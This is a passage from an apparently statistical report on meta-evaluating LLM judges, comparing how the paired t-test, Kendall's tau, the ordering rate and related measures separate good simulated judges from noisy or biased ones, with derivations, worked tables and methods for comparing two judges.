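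That recommendation helps less with the simulated judges than one might hope. All ten find the right difference on average, so the size of the gap cannot expose L10 except through the extra scatter in its estimates. (The panel also rejected the standardised effect size as a measure of a questionnaire's quality, a warning for anyone who hopes to rescue the t-test that way.)

The practice continues in that field despite old advice against it. *A Systematic Review Evaluating Psychometric Properties of Parent or Caregiver Report Instruments*, which covers questionnaires about child maltreatment, found that most such checks relied on a t or F value alone to confirm that two groups differed.

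### When bad judges shrink the gap, or invent one

The simulation may be unfair to the t-test, because every simulated judge gets the gap right on average, and many real judges probably don't. A judge that often misses errors scores good and bad outputs more alike. This shrinks the gap as well as adding noise, and a smaller gap means a smaller t.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) works out this effect for pass/fail judges used to certify that a model's failure rate is below some limit. A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good answers it wrongly flags. The failure rate it reports is therefore FPR + (TPR − FPR) × the true failure rate, so any difference in true failure rates is multiplied by TPR − FPR in the judge's scores.

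If the limit is 25% and a model really fails 15% of the time, a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good answers shrinks the ten-point margin to eight points. A judge that catches 60% and wrongly flags 40% shrinks it to two. This poor judge would need roughly nineteen times as many items to give equally strong evidence, a larger increase than L10 needs compared with L1. The t-test would therefore be more sensitive to this kind of poor judging than to L10's. Still, a larger sample overcomes this weakness as well. With the 10,000 judged items that Feng and colleagues use in one illustration, a two-point margin is about four standard errors, so the poor judge passes comfortably if its two error rates are known.

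Feng and colleagues also separate measuring the judge from testing the model, which the t-test in meta-evaluation combines. They measure the judge's error rates on a small set of human labels, then use those rates to set the threshold for a test of the model. The judge's quality is therefore an input to the test and is not inferred from its result.

Worse, the judge may prefer one model for a bad reason. LaaJMeter excludes this possibility because its biases apply to items, not models. But real judges may favour longer or more confident answers. If the better model also writes longer ones, a judge that responds to little except length will produce a very low p-value.

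Low noise makes this problem worse. If a judge gives one of two equally good models an extra 0.3 points for its style, then with L1's noise and 1,000 items, the expected t is 3.9 and the difference is significant in about 99% of runs. With L10's noise, the expected t is 1.5 and the difference is significant in about 44% of runs.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found a similar pattern in simulations that compared biased judges with human labels. On rating scales such as 1 to 5, the false positive rate was worst when agreement between judge and humans was around 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". It returned to the intended level only when agreement was above 0.99. This is probably because, as the 0.3-point example suggests, when a judge's random errors shrink, a small systematic preference that those errors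 had hidden becomes statistically significant. Arawjo also describes a real judge in "substantial agreement" with human raters whose raw scores produced a highly significant but false finding.

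## Why does rank correlation still separate them?

Cross-model τ uses the same two lists of 100 scores as the t-test, but it measures how similarly the two lists order the items and doesn't use the true scores. Amram and colleagues expected a good judge to put the items in much the same order for both models, because the same inputs tend to be hard for both. They also expected τ to separate the judges best when the two models are close in quality, because only good judges would notice subtle differences.

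Their premise about hard inputs is plausible for IBM's own translator. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (Froimovich, Gal et al., 2025) describes IBM's system for testing it, which includes an LLM judge with a seven-point scale. The judge gave code containing the COBOL statement ADD an average score of 5.04, and code containing CALL an average of 2. If the inputs differ this much, successive versions of a translator will probably struggle with the same ones. But because these scores come from the judge, CALL may be hard to judge as well as hard to translate.

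The table gives the average τ that Amram and colleagues report for each simulated judge at five of their ten model distances.

| Judge | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 5 | Distance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| L2 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| L3 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| L4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| L5 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
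| L6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| L7 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| L8 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| L9 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| L10 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

At every distance, the average τ falls from L1 to L10, with a few ties but no reversals. The worst judge's τ is 0.31 below the best judge's at distance 1 and 0.23 below it at distance 10. Increasing the distance from 1 to 10 lowers τ less, by 0.11 for L1 and 0.03 for L10. Amram and colleagues conclude that τ is useful even when a developer knows the model distance only roughly, and they propose a passing mark of about 0.70. Distance still matters somewhat, since L1 at distance 10 scores about the same as L4 at distance 1.

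### From shared variance to τ

Pick two items at random and subtract the judge's score for the second from its score for the first, once for model A and once for model B. The pair is concordant if both differences have the same sign. When the scores are normally distributed, the chance of this depends only on r, the Pearson correlation between the two lists:

chance of the same order = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

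Here arcsin(r) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is r. Since τ is the chance of the same order minus the chance of the opposite order,

expected τ = (2/π) arcsin r

An r of 0.5 gives a τ of 0.33, and an r of 0.9 gives 0.71. This relation between r and τ is more than a century old. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2010) notes that the underlying probability formula is usually named after Sheppard, although Stieltjes proposed it earlier. *Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation* (2023) calls the relation Greiner's identity and proves it for all elliptical distributions, which include the normal distribution and some with much heavier tails.

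What determines r? Each score has a part that the item contributes to both lists, such as its difficulty, and a part that appears in only one list, such as the noise in that score. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* derives what happens to each part. Independent errors increase the variance of each list but average out of the covariance, whereas anything common to both lists adds to the covariance as well. If the two lists have equal variance, then

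r = variance common to both lists ÷ total variance of one list

If their variances differ, the denominator is the square root of their product.

Noise increases only the denominator of r. If the common variance is 40 and the noise variance is 1, r is 40/41, or 0.98, and the expected τ is 0.86. Raising the noise variance to 25 lowers r to 40/65, or 0.62, and the expected τ to 0.42.

Psychologists have long known this relationship as attenuation. *A standard for test reliability in group research*, citing Spearman, gives the observed correlation between two measures as the correlation between their true scores times the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Reliability here is the share of a measure's variance that is not noise. If a judge is equally reliable on both models, its cross-model r is therefore its reliability times the correlation between the models' true scores. LaaJMeter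 makes neighbouring models almost identical item by item, so that correlation is close to 1 and nearly all the differences in τ come from the judges' reliability.

A good judge would also get a low τ if the models' true scores were less correlated. For two models whose true scores had equal variance but correlated at only 0.5, L1's τ would average about 0.31, well below L10's τ in the published table.

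None of these formulas includes the number of items. For normally distributed scores, Xu and colleagues give (2/π) arcsin r as the expected τ at every sample size, so adding items only reduces the variation around that value. By their variance formula, the standard deviation of τ across runs would be about 0.02 for L1 and 0.05 for L10 with 100 items. With 1,000 items, it would be less than 0.01 for L1 and about 0.02 for L10. These figures treat each judge's scores as normal, which is only roughly right. As the number of items grows, L10's p-value approaches zero, like the other judges' p-values, but its τ converges to about 0.48.

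This also makes a single run much more informative. With 100 items at distance 1, L10, the worse judge, would almost never get a higher τ than L1, and would get a higher τ than L5 about one time in a hundred. With the p-value, L10 came out ahead of L1 about one time in five and ahead of L5 about two times in five.

### Reconstructing the τ table

The arcsine formula assumes normally distributed scores, but L1's scores as a whole are not normally distributed because most of its noise falls on eight items. Applied to L1's full lists, the formula would give a τ of 0.75 instead of the published 0.79. The solution is to group the 4,950 pairs of items by whether they contain zero, one or two badly judged items, and to apply the formula to each group. Each judge's τ is then the average of the three results, weighted by the number of pairs in each group.

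The calculation needs the variance of the true scores, which Amram and colleagues do not publish. This report uses a variance of 40, fitted to make the results match their table. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.3 points on the 30-point scale.

The next table compares M0 with M1 for L1 at distance 1. The variances of two independent scores add when you subtract one from the other, so the common variance for two well-judged items is 2 × 40 = 80. Noise adds 2 × 1 to each model's total, and the real changes between M0 and M1 add a further 2 × 0.75 to M1's.

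| Items in the pair | Number of pairs | Common variance | Total variance, M0 | Total variance, M1 | r | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both well judged | 4,186 | 80 | 82 | 83.5 | 0.967 | 0.836 |
| One well, one badly judged | 736 | 84 | 110 | 111.5 | 0.758 | 0.548 |
| Both badly judged | 28 | 80 | 130 | 131.5 | 0.612 | 0.419 |

In the middle row, the badly judged item's bias is the same for both models, so it adds 4 to the common variance and slightly raises τ. In the last row, both items come from L1's only weak set and have the same bias, so the bias cancels.

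The weighted average is

(4,186 × 0.836 + 736 × 0.548 + 28 × 0.419) ÷ 4,950 = 0.79

L10 is as noisy as L1 on each badly judged item, but it has many more of these items. Only 190 of its pairs consist of two well-judged items, while 3,160 consist of two badly judged ones. In most of those 3,160 pairs, the two items come from different weak sets, so their biases do not cancel. These pairs have a common variance of 88, a total variance for M0 of 138, and a τ of 0.44. L10's overall τ comes to 0.49, compared with the published 0.48.

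With the variance still at 40, the same method gives these values for other judges:

| Judge | Published, distance 1 | Calculated, distance 1 | Published, distance 10 | Calculated, distance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| L3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| L5 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| L8 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| L10 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The five judges left out fit equally well, within about 0.02. This match is closer than the one for the reconstructed p-values, although here one number, the variance, was free to vary. It can't vary much. A variance of 30 would give 0.76 for L1 and 0.44 for L10 at distance 1, and a variance of 50 would give 0.81 and 0.53.

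The τ values also support the earlier conclusion that the 5 in N(0, 5) is a standard deviation. If it were a variance, no true-score variance would fit the τ values of both L1 and L10. A value that matched L1's τ of 0.79 would give L10 a τ of about 0.67.

### What the spread of the items does to τ

τ depends on the variance of the true scores as well as on each judge's noise, so the fitted variance of 40, a property of the benchmark, affects every judge's result. If the variance were 10 instead, halving the standard deviation, L1 would average a τ of about 0.63 at distance 1 and L10 about 0.27. L1's τ would then be similar to L5's on the original benchmark, although L1's scoring had not changed. Conversely, if noise from the real judge used to simulate the true scores added to their spread, it would raise τ for all ten judges.

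Zhu found the same dependence in KR-20 and identifies it as range restriction, an effect long known in psychological testing. The effect could be large for real judges. Noise made up 44.7% of the variance in the scores that Yagubyan collected on uniformly good answers. If two lists of such scores shared the other 55.3%, the arcsine formula would give a τ of about 0.37. That is lower than L10's τ, although the noise of Yagubyan's judges was closer to L2's.

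So τ, unlike the t-test, doesn't depend on the number of items, but it does depend on how varied they are. A developer can safely compare two judges' τ values if both judges scored the same outputs, but values from different benchmarks are much harder to compare.

### Why τ falls as the models move apart

τ falls because LaaJMeter raises the scores of some items and lowers others at each step, which changes their order. Each step adds 0.75 to the variance of the true differences. After ten steps, this variance is 7.5, and the true scores of M0 and M10 correlate at about 0.92 instead of 0.99. The growing gap in average quality does not itself lower τ. If M10 were exactly five points better than M0 on every item, the order of the items would be unchanged and τ would be the same as for two identical models.

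τ would therefore fall even for a judge with no noise, from a little over 0.9 at distance 1 to about 0.74 at distance 10. L1 comes closest to this limit, so its τ falls the most of the ten. L10's scores already contain so much noise that a little more unshared variance lowers its τ less. The arcsine curve widens this difference because it is steepest near r = 1. A drop of 0.01 in r lowers τ by about 0.025 for L1's well-judged pairs but by only about 0.008 for most of L10's badly judged ones.

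Amram and colleagues were right that τ separates the judges best when the models are close. This happens because the models' true scores are then nearly the same, so noise is the main reason the two lists disagree. The reason they give doesn't explain the result, because detecting a subtle improvement from M0 to M1 does not increase a judge's τ. When the order of the items really changes, an accurate judge will report that change, which lowers its τ.

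### What ranks add to Pearson's r

Rank correlation does better than the t-test mostly because it measures shared variance, which Pearson's r also does. With the fitted variance of 40, r would be about 0.92 for L1 and 0.68 for L10 at distance 1, and about 0.86 for L1 and 0.64 for L10 at distance 10. Like τ, r would separate the judges clearly, change little with distance, and approach a fixed value as the number of items grew.

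Ranks protect against outliers. *Statistical dependence* (2018) gives an example with 500 points simulated from a normal distribution with a correlation of −0.5. Adding three outliers changed the sample r to −0.36. Xu and colleagues show that if a fixed share of points, however small, becomes extreme enough, the expected r approaches the correlation among those points alone. With 1% of such points, τ keeps about 98% of the value it would have had without them, plus a small contribution from the outliers. Judge scores usually have a fixed range, so they can't be arbitrarily extreme. But if a program recorded a zero whenever it failed to read the judge's answer, a few such failures could noticeably distort r.

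τ also does not depend on how the judge spaces its scores. A judge might use the top of its scale sparingly, so that going from 27 to 28 takes a much larger improvement than going from 12 to 13. Stretching or compressing the scale can change r, but τ stays the same as long as higher quality still gets a higher score. *Dependence in elliptical partial correlation graphs* (2020) shows that the arcsine relation still recovers the correlation between the unstretched variables.

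Pearson's r treats every step on a scale as equal, which is hard to justify for scales like the one that Froimovich and colleagues describe. Their step from 2 to 3 separates translations that can't be corrected from those that can be fixed with major effort, while the step from 6 to 7 is mostly about concise, idiomatic code.

A seven-point scale also produces many ties, and stretching the scale cannot order items that the judge scored the same. Even if 100 items were spread as evenly as possible over the seven scores, 13% of the pairs would be tied. Real scores cluster, so the share would usually be higher.

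When the scores are normal and free of outliers, using only ranks loses some information. Xu and colleagues compared how precisely each statistic estimates the underlying correlation in large samples. To be equally precise, an estimate based on τ needs about 10% more items than one based on r when the correlation is near zero, and about 21% more when it is near 1. An estimate based on Spearman's ρ needs about 44% more items than one based on r when the correlation is near 1.

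Ranks have no general advantage with real evaluators either. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared correlation measures on 30 sets of human ratings and 32 automatic evaluators, 18 of which were OpenAI models with different prompts and settings. They tested whether each pair of evaluators differed in correlation with the human scores, then averaged the p-values, so a lower average means that the measure separates evaluators better. With all outputs pooled, the averages were 0.107 for Pearson's r, 0.118 for Spearman's ρ and 0.125 for Kendall's τ. The order was the same when they calculated the correlations separately for each system, which is closer to scoring one model over a benchmark. The differences are small, and the study correlated evaluators' scores with human ratings rather than correlating one judge's scores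 for two models.

Gao and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo score each output up to ten times and averaged the results, which allowed more distinct scores. They expected its measured agreement with people to improve at first. Pearson's r rose when they calculated it over all outputs, but τ barely changed.

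## Does the t-test fare better when its full result is used?

Amram and colleagues compared τ, which measures the strength of a relationship, with a p-value, which does not. One could equally compare the t-test's standardised effect size, which does measure strength, with the rank correlation's p-value.

τ would lose it. When two lists of 100 scores are unrelated, τ varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.07, by the variance formula that Xu and colleagues give. The lowest average τ in the IBM results, L10's 0.44 at distance 9, is more than six standard deviations above zero. A table of p-values for τ would read 0.00 for every judge at every distance, and the t-test would look like the better statistic. Researchers who correlate evaluators with human ratings meet the same problem. In machine translation, as Graham and Baldwin (2014), in *Testing for Significance of Increased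 Correlation with Human Judgment*, point out, almost any metric that scores whole documents correlates with human judgment significantly better than zero.

So a fair test has to compare strength with strength.

### The t statistic and the effect size

The t statistic still ranks the judges when their p-values all appear as 0.00. The table uses the formula for expected t from the p-value reconstruction, with 100 items.

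| Distance | Expected t, L1 | Expected t, L10 | Effect size, L1 | Effect size, L10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 3.8 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 13.7 | 7.2 | 1.37 | 0.72 |

The other eight judges fall between these two in the right order, because each extra weak set adds noise. At distance 5, a t of 3.8 gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.0001 and a t of 8.1 gives roughly one in a trillion, but both become 0.00 when rounded to two decimals.

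The effect size, t divided by √n, does not grow with the number of items, but it still depends on the gap between the models. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* calls it a signal-to-noise measure, which is close to what a developer wants to know about a judge, but the signal here is that gap. For example, L10's effect size at distance 5 is twice L1's at distance 1.

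Developers also have to choose the right one of several effect sizes. According to Lakens, many researchers think the paired version exaggerates the true effect because pairing removes the ordinary variation between people (here, items). They prefer to divide by the standard deviation of the scores themselves. When grading a judge, this would discard most of the useful information, because the large differences in quality between items would mask the judge's noise. With the true-score variance of 40 fitted earlier, the alternative effect sizes at distance 5 would be about 0.37 for L1 and 0.31 for L10, instead of 0.81 and 0.38.

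### How well does each statistic separate L1 from L10?

Dividing each gap by its standard error makes the gap of 4.3 in t comparable with the gap of 0.28 in τ. In a single run, each judge scores 100 items once for both models.

*Connecting Sharpe ratio and Student t-statistic, and beyond* (2018), a paper on a measure of investment performance that is itself a t statistic divided by √n, gives an approximation from which the standard error of t follows:

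standard error of t ≈ √(1 + t² / (2(n − 1)))

The 1 comes from uncertainty about the mean difference, and the other term comes from uncertainty about the standard deviation of the differences. At distance 1, the standard error is about 1.0 for both judges, so the gap of 1.2 between them has a standard error of √2, or about 1.4. For τ, the gap is 0.31, and the formula from Xu and colleagues gives standard errors of 0.024 for L1 and 0.051 for L10, which combine to 0.056.

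| Distance | Gap in t, in standard errors | Gap in τ, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The effect size has the same ratios of gap to standard error as t, because dividing by √n shrinks both equally. More items improve t and τ in the same proportion. At distance 1, the t-test would need about 45 times as many items as τ to separate these two judges equally well. At distance 5 it would need about three times as many, and at distance 10 about the same number.

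The objection to the IBM comparison therefore holds only for models that differ a lot. I think similar models matter more, since a developer who tests a judge on successive versions of one translator will usually be comparing similar ones.

These figures rest on two approximations. First, the formulas assume normally distributed scores, but most of L1's noise falls on eight items, which makes its standard deviation, and so its t, less stable than the formulas imply. Allowing for this lowers the t-test's figures at distances 5 and 10 to about 2.4 and 3.1. τ is affected less, because one badly misjudged item can reverse only the pairs it belongs to. Second, the calculation treats the two judges' runs as independent. If both judges score the same outputs, and M10 happens to be only four points better than M0 on those items, both values of t will be lower, and the gap between them will vary less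 than the table suggests. On balance, τ probably still does slightly better, even at distance 10.

### The correlation inside the t-test

The t-test's weakness on close models follows from a formula that Lakens gives for the variance of the differences:

s² = SD_A² + SD_B² − 2 × r × SD_A × SD_B

SD_A and SD_B are the standard deviations of the judge's scores for the two models, and r is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. So the paired t-test already includes the cross-model correlation. A noisier judge has a lower r, which makes s larger and t smaller.

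However, t then combines s with the mean difference, which has the same expected value for all ten judges and varies by chance from run to run. At distance 1, the mean difference averages half a point, with a standard error of 0.26 for L1 and 0.64 for L10, so L10's standard error is larger than the average difference itself. At distance 10, the average difference is five points, and chance matters much less.

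That suggests ignoring the mean and comparing the judges on s alone. By the same normal approximation, L1 and L10 differ in s by 7.8 standard errors at distance 1 and 5.9 at distance 10. Allowing for L1's uneven noise reduces these to about 6.0 and 5.1. Either way, s does better than τ. The t-test's full result therefore does contain a good measure of judge quality. People don't normally report s, but anyone can calculate it from the mean difference, t and the number of items.

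Using s to measure real judges would be risky, because a judge that gave only scores between 14 and 16 would have a small s however badly it judged. The simulation doesn't reveal this weakness because its ten judges all use the 30-point scale in the same way. τ doesn't depend on how widely a judge spreads its scores.

### The ordering rate

Amram and colleagues report these averages for the ordering rate, the share of items on which the better model scores at least as high:

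| Judge | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 4 | Distance 5 | Distance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 64.8% | 74.3% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 94.4% |
| L2 | 64.6% | 71.5% | 80.4% | 84.6% | 92.7% |
| L3 | 62.5% | 70.6% | 79.7% | 82.5% | 92.2% |
| L4 | 62.4% | 68.4% | 77.5% | 81.1% | 89.8% |
| L5 | 61.6% | 67.1% | 76.3% | 78.9% | 88.4% |
| L6 | 61.1% | 67.3% | 74.1% | 76.7% | 86.9% |
| L7 | 59.6% | 65.3% | 73.1% | 75.8% | 85.5% |
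| L8 | 59.5% | 64.5% | 72.0% | 73.9% | 84.2% |
| L9 | 58.8% | 63.4% | 70.8% | 72.8% | 83.7% |
| L10 | 57.2% | 61.1% | 67.5% | 69.8% | 79.9% |

The ordering rate ranks the judges correctly almost everywhere, but it depends more on the distance between the models than on the judge. L1's rate rises by 30 points from distance 1 to distance 10, while the difference between L1 and L10 is at most 17 points at any distance. Amram and colleagues note that L3 reaches about 80% at distance 4, and that the much noisier L10 reaches the same rate at distance 10. They conclude that the ordering rate is useful only to someone who can estimate the distance carefully.

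The ordering rate behaves this way because it is a kind of effect size. Lakens describes a similar measure, the common language effect size, which for paired data is the probability that one measurement exceeds the other. If the differences are normally distributed, that probability is Φ(mean difference ÷ s), so it rises when the mean difference grows or s shrinks.

The two routes to 80% show this. At distance 4, the gap is two points. L3 should order about 81% of its well-judged items correctly and 61% of its badly judged ones, and since 76 of its 100 items are well judged, the average is 77%. At distance 10, the gap is five points, which is enough for L10 to get about 95% of its well-judged items and 75% of its badly judged ones. Only 20 of its items are well judged, so it averages 79%. (These calculated rates run between one and five points below the published ones, as they do elsewhere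 in the table. Tied scores, which count as successes, could explain the shortfall, but the published formulas should produce hardly any.)

The distance also limits the score a judge can get. M1 is truly better than M0 on only about three items in four, so even a judge with no noise would get about 75% at distance 1, which makes L1's 64.8% less poor than it seems.

In a single run, the ordering rate separates L1 from L10 by about 1.1 standard errors at distance 1, 2.9 at distance 5 and 3.1 at distance 10. This is similar to the t-test's separation and, for close models, much smaller than τ's. The tie problem is easier to fix, because tied pairs can be excluded. *Not normal*, a simulation study of effect sizes, does this when it computes the common language effect size.

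### How uncertain is one τ?

L1 and L10 are extreme cases. A developer is more likely to choose between judges like L3 and L4, whose average τ values at distance 1 are 0.71 and 0.67.

With 100 items and a τ near 0.7, the standard error is about 0.033, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.76. The Fisher transformation, using the constants for τ listed in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021), gives nearly the same interval. The gap of 0.04 between L3 and L4 is smaller than its standard error of 0.048, so L4 would get the higher τ in about one run in five. With the proposed passing mark of 0.70, L3 would pass about six times in ten and L4 about two times in ten.

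A test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result, would need roughly 1,100 items to detect the difference between L3 and L4 if the two runs were independent. Lakens gives 80% as the generally accepted minimum. Few specialised benchmarks have that many items.

The formula behind these figures assumes normally distributed scores without ties, which real judges rarely produce. The bootstrap avoids that assumption. *SteuerLLM* (2026), which introduces a language model for German tax law, used it to compute a 95% interval for the τ-b between an automated LLM evaluator and human graders. The paper resampled the scored statements with replacement many times, recalculated τ-b each time, and took the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

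### Comparing two judges directly

Suppose one judge gets a one-sided p-value of 0.03 on a benchmark and another gets 0.20. Only the first judge detected the difference between the models, but this is weak evidence that it is the better judge. The p-values correspond to t values of about 1.9 and 0.85, which are only about 0.7 standard errors of the difference apart. Two equally good judges would differ by at least that much nearly half of the time.

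Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*, warn against this inference. Their objection goes beyond the arbitrariness of the 0.05 threshold. Gelman (2019), in *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, compares two-sided p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Most researchers would call the first no evidence and the second strong evidence, but if they came from identical experiments, the underlying results would be only 1.1 standard errors apart.

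Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a better habit but too cautious. For two independent and equally precise estimates, the intervals stop overlapping only when the gap is about 40% larger than a direct test at the 5% level requires. The rule can be further off when the judges score the same items. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) used Krippendorff's α to measure agreement within panels of graders on 15 scores for Thai bar-exam essays. The human panel's interval (−0.09 to 0.71) overlapped the LLM panel's (0.54 to 0.91), but the interval for the difference ran from 0.03 to 0.76, excluding zero, and the LLM panel agreed more closely in 98.5% of the resamples.

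That study used a paired bootstrap, which works for almost any statistic. To compare two judges on cross-model τ, a developer would:

1. Draw 100 items from the 100 in the benchmark, allowing repeats, and keep all four scores for each item (two judges, two models).
2. Calculate each judge's τ on that sample and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat several thousand times and see whether the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero.

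Each bootstrap resample uses the same items for both judges, so an unusually easy or hard draw affects both and partly cancels when their scores are subtracted. A resample can include an item more than once, and the copies tie with each other, which is a reason to use τ-b, since it accounts for ties. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) used this paired bootstrap to test differences in Spearman's ρ between LLMs and people who ranked new business ventures. With 30 projects, even a difference of 0.29 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and one human expert had a p-value of 0.063.

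There is also a formula for Pearson correlations, the Williams test, which Graham and Baldwin introduced for comparing translation metrics. Let r₁₃ and r₂₃ be the correlations of judges 1 and 2 with the human labels, and r₁₂ the correlation between the judges. Then

t = (r₁₃ − r₂₃) × √((n − 1)(1 + r₁₂)) ÷ √(2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (r₁₃ + r₂₃)²(1 − r₁₂)³/4)

where K = 1 − r₁₂² − r₁₃² − r₂₃² + 2r₁₂r₁₃r₂₃, and t has n − 3 degrees of freedom. The more closely the two judges agree with each other, the smaller the difference the test can detect.

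*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports correlations with human ratings of 0.340 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.275 for LLaMA-3-8B, and a correlation of 0.531 between the two judges. On 200 items, these correlations would give a t of about 1.0, compared with about 0.7 from a test that treated the judges as independent. Neither is close to significant, and a difference of that size would need about 760 items to reach the 5% level.

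When Graham and Baldwin applied the test to the metrics in a 2012 translation competition, many apparent wins were not statistically significant. For Spanish to English, the metric with the highest correlation was not significantly better than the next four. Across the competition, only 34% of metrics significantly beat BLEU for a given language pair.

The Williams test does not suit cross-model correlations, though, because it compares correlations that share a variable. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) distinguish these from correlations with no shared variable in *cocor*, their free software package for comparing correlations. When two judges are compared with the same human labels, both correlations include those labels, so the Williams test applies. Two judges' cross-model correlations involve four separate lists of scores, so they need a different test, such as Steiger's version of Dunn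 and Clark's z, which the package also includes.

Even with human labels, the Williams test may miss real differences when the correlations are modest. Deutsch and colleagues made a worse version of the summary metric ROUGE by computing it on only a random share of each summary's words. The Williams test almost never identified the full version as better. They attribute this to ROUGE's low correlations with human ratings, around 0.6 for whole systems and 0.3 for single summaries. In a 2019 translation competition where correlations averaged 0.9, the test found significant differences in 81 of 231 pairs of metrics. When they shifted the average to 0.6, it found only three.

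A permutation test did best in the simulation. It puts the two metrics' scores on a common scale, swaps them for a random selection of summaries, and counts how often the swapped scores produce a larger difference in correlation than the real ones.

Deutsch and colleagues also found that 95% intervals built by resampling only the items contained the correlation from a fresh set of systems and inputs in just 58% to 73% of trials. Resampling the systems as well raised this to between 82% and 98%. A cross-model τ uses only two models, which is too few to resample. If a paired bootstrap favours one judge, the result therefore holds for similar items and those two models. A developer who wants to know about other models has to repeat the comparison on them.

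## When does a bad judge earn a high rank correlation?

A judge that scores each output only by the length of the input gives identical lists of scores to any two models that translate the same 100 programs, so its cross-model τ is 1. This is higher than the τ of a noise-free judge in the IBM simulation, which would be a little over 0.9 at best. Yet the input-length judge can't tell any two models apart, because its scores don't depend on what they wrote.

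The standard deviation of the differences, s, separated the ten simulated judges better than τ did, but this judge also gets a perfect score on s because every difference is zero. It gets a perfect ordering rate too, because Amram and colleagues count ties as successes.

The t-test detects the input-length judge because the mean difference is zero whichever models the developer compares, which leaves t undefined (0/0). If the judge's scores had a little random noise, it would pass at the 0.05 level in only one run in twenty. The test is clearest on models that are far apart, although Amram and colleagues found it uninformative there. At distance 5, even L10 should pass about 98% of the time, so a judge that fails is probably not responding to the models' quality. The t-test thus detects a judge whose scores do not reflect the difference between two models, whereas τ falls when a judge is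 noisy.

A real judge may base its scores partly on the input program rather than the translation. IBM's judge gave much lower scores to translations of COBOL programs containing the statement CALL than to translations of programs containing ADD. A judge could produce the same pattern, and a high cross-model τ, by marking down every program that contains CALL without reading the translation.

### Bias that both models share

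The input-length judge is an extreme case of bias that depends on the item. This kind of bias affects both lists of scores, and τ rises with the share of variance the lists have in common, whatever the source of that variance.

The calculation that reproduced the published τ values can show the size of this effect. Keep the true-score variance at 40 and the noise as it was, but raise the standard deviation of the bias in the weak sets from 2 points to 10. Most pairs of L10's items come from two different weak sets. For a pair of this kind, with neighbouring models M0 and M1:

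- The true scores contribute 2 × 40 = 80 to the variance of the difference between the two items, and the biases contribute 2 × 100 = 200. Both parts are the same for M0 and M1, so the common variance is 280.
- Noise adds 2 × 25 = 50, which makes the total 330 for M0. The real changes between the models add another 1.5 for M1.
- The correlation is 280 / √(330 × 331.5) = 0.847, and τ is (2/π) arcsin 0.847 = 0.64. With the original bias it was 0.44.

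Judge-truth τ compares the judge's scores for M0 with the true scores, which contain no bias. The two sets of scores therefore share a variance of only 80, and their correlation is 80 / √(80 × 330) = 0.492. This gives a τ of 0.33, down from 0.55.

The other kinds of pair work the same way, and the bottom row weights them by number.

| Items in the pair | Pairs | Cross-model τ, bias 2 | Cross-model τ, bias 10 | Judge-truth τ, bias 2 | Judge-truth τ, bias 10 |
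|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both well judged | 190 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One well, one badly judged | 1,600 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Both badly judged, same set | 280 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Both badly judged, different sets | 2,880 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| All pairs | 4,950 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The larger bias raises L10's cross-model τ to 0.65, L5's value in the published table, but it also raises L10's typical error from 4.8 to 10.0 points on a 30-point scale. A developer who chose between the two versions of L10 by cross-model τ would pick the one with the larger errors.

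A bias of 10 points is a third of the scale, so this is a severe case. With a standard deviation of 5, the effect is smaller but in the same direction, with a cross-model τ of 0.54 and a judge-truth τ of 0.52.

The t-test doesn't reveal item bias, because the bias cancels between the two models. This is harmless if a developer only wants to know which of two models is better on the same items, but if the developer uses the judge to decide which translations a programmer should repair, the bias could send the programmer to the wrong ones.

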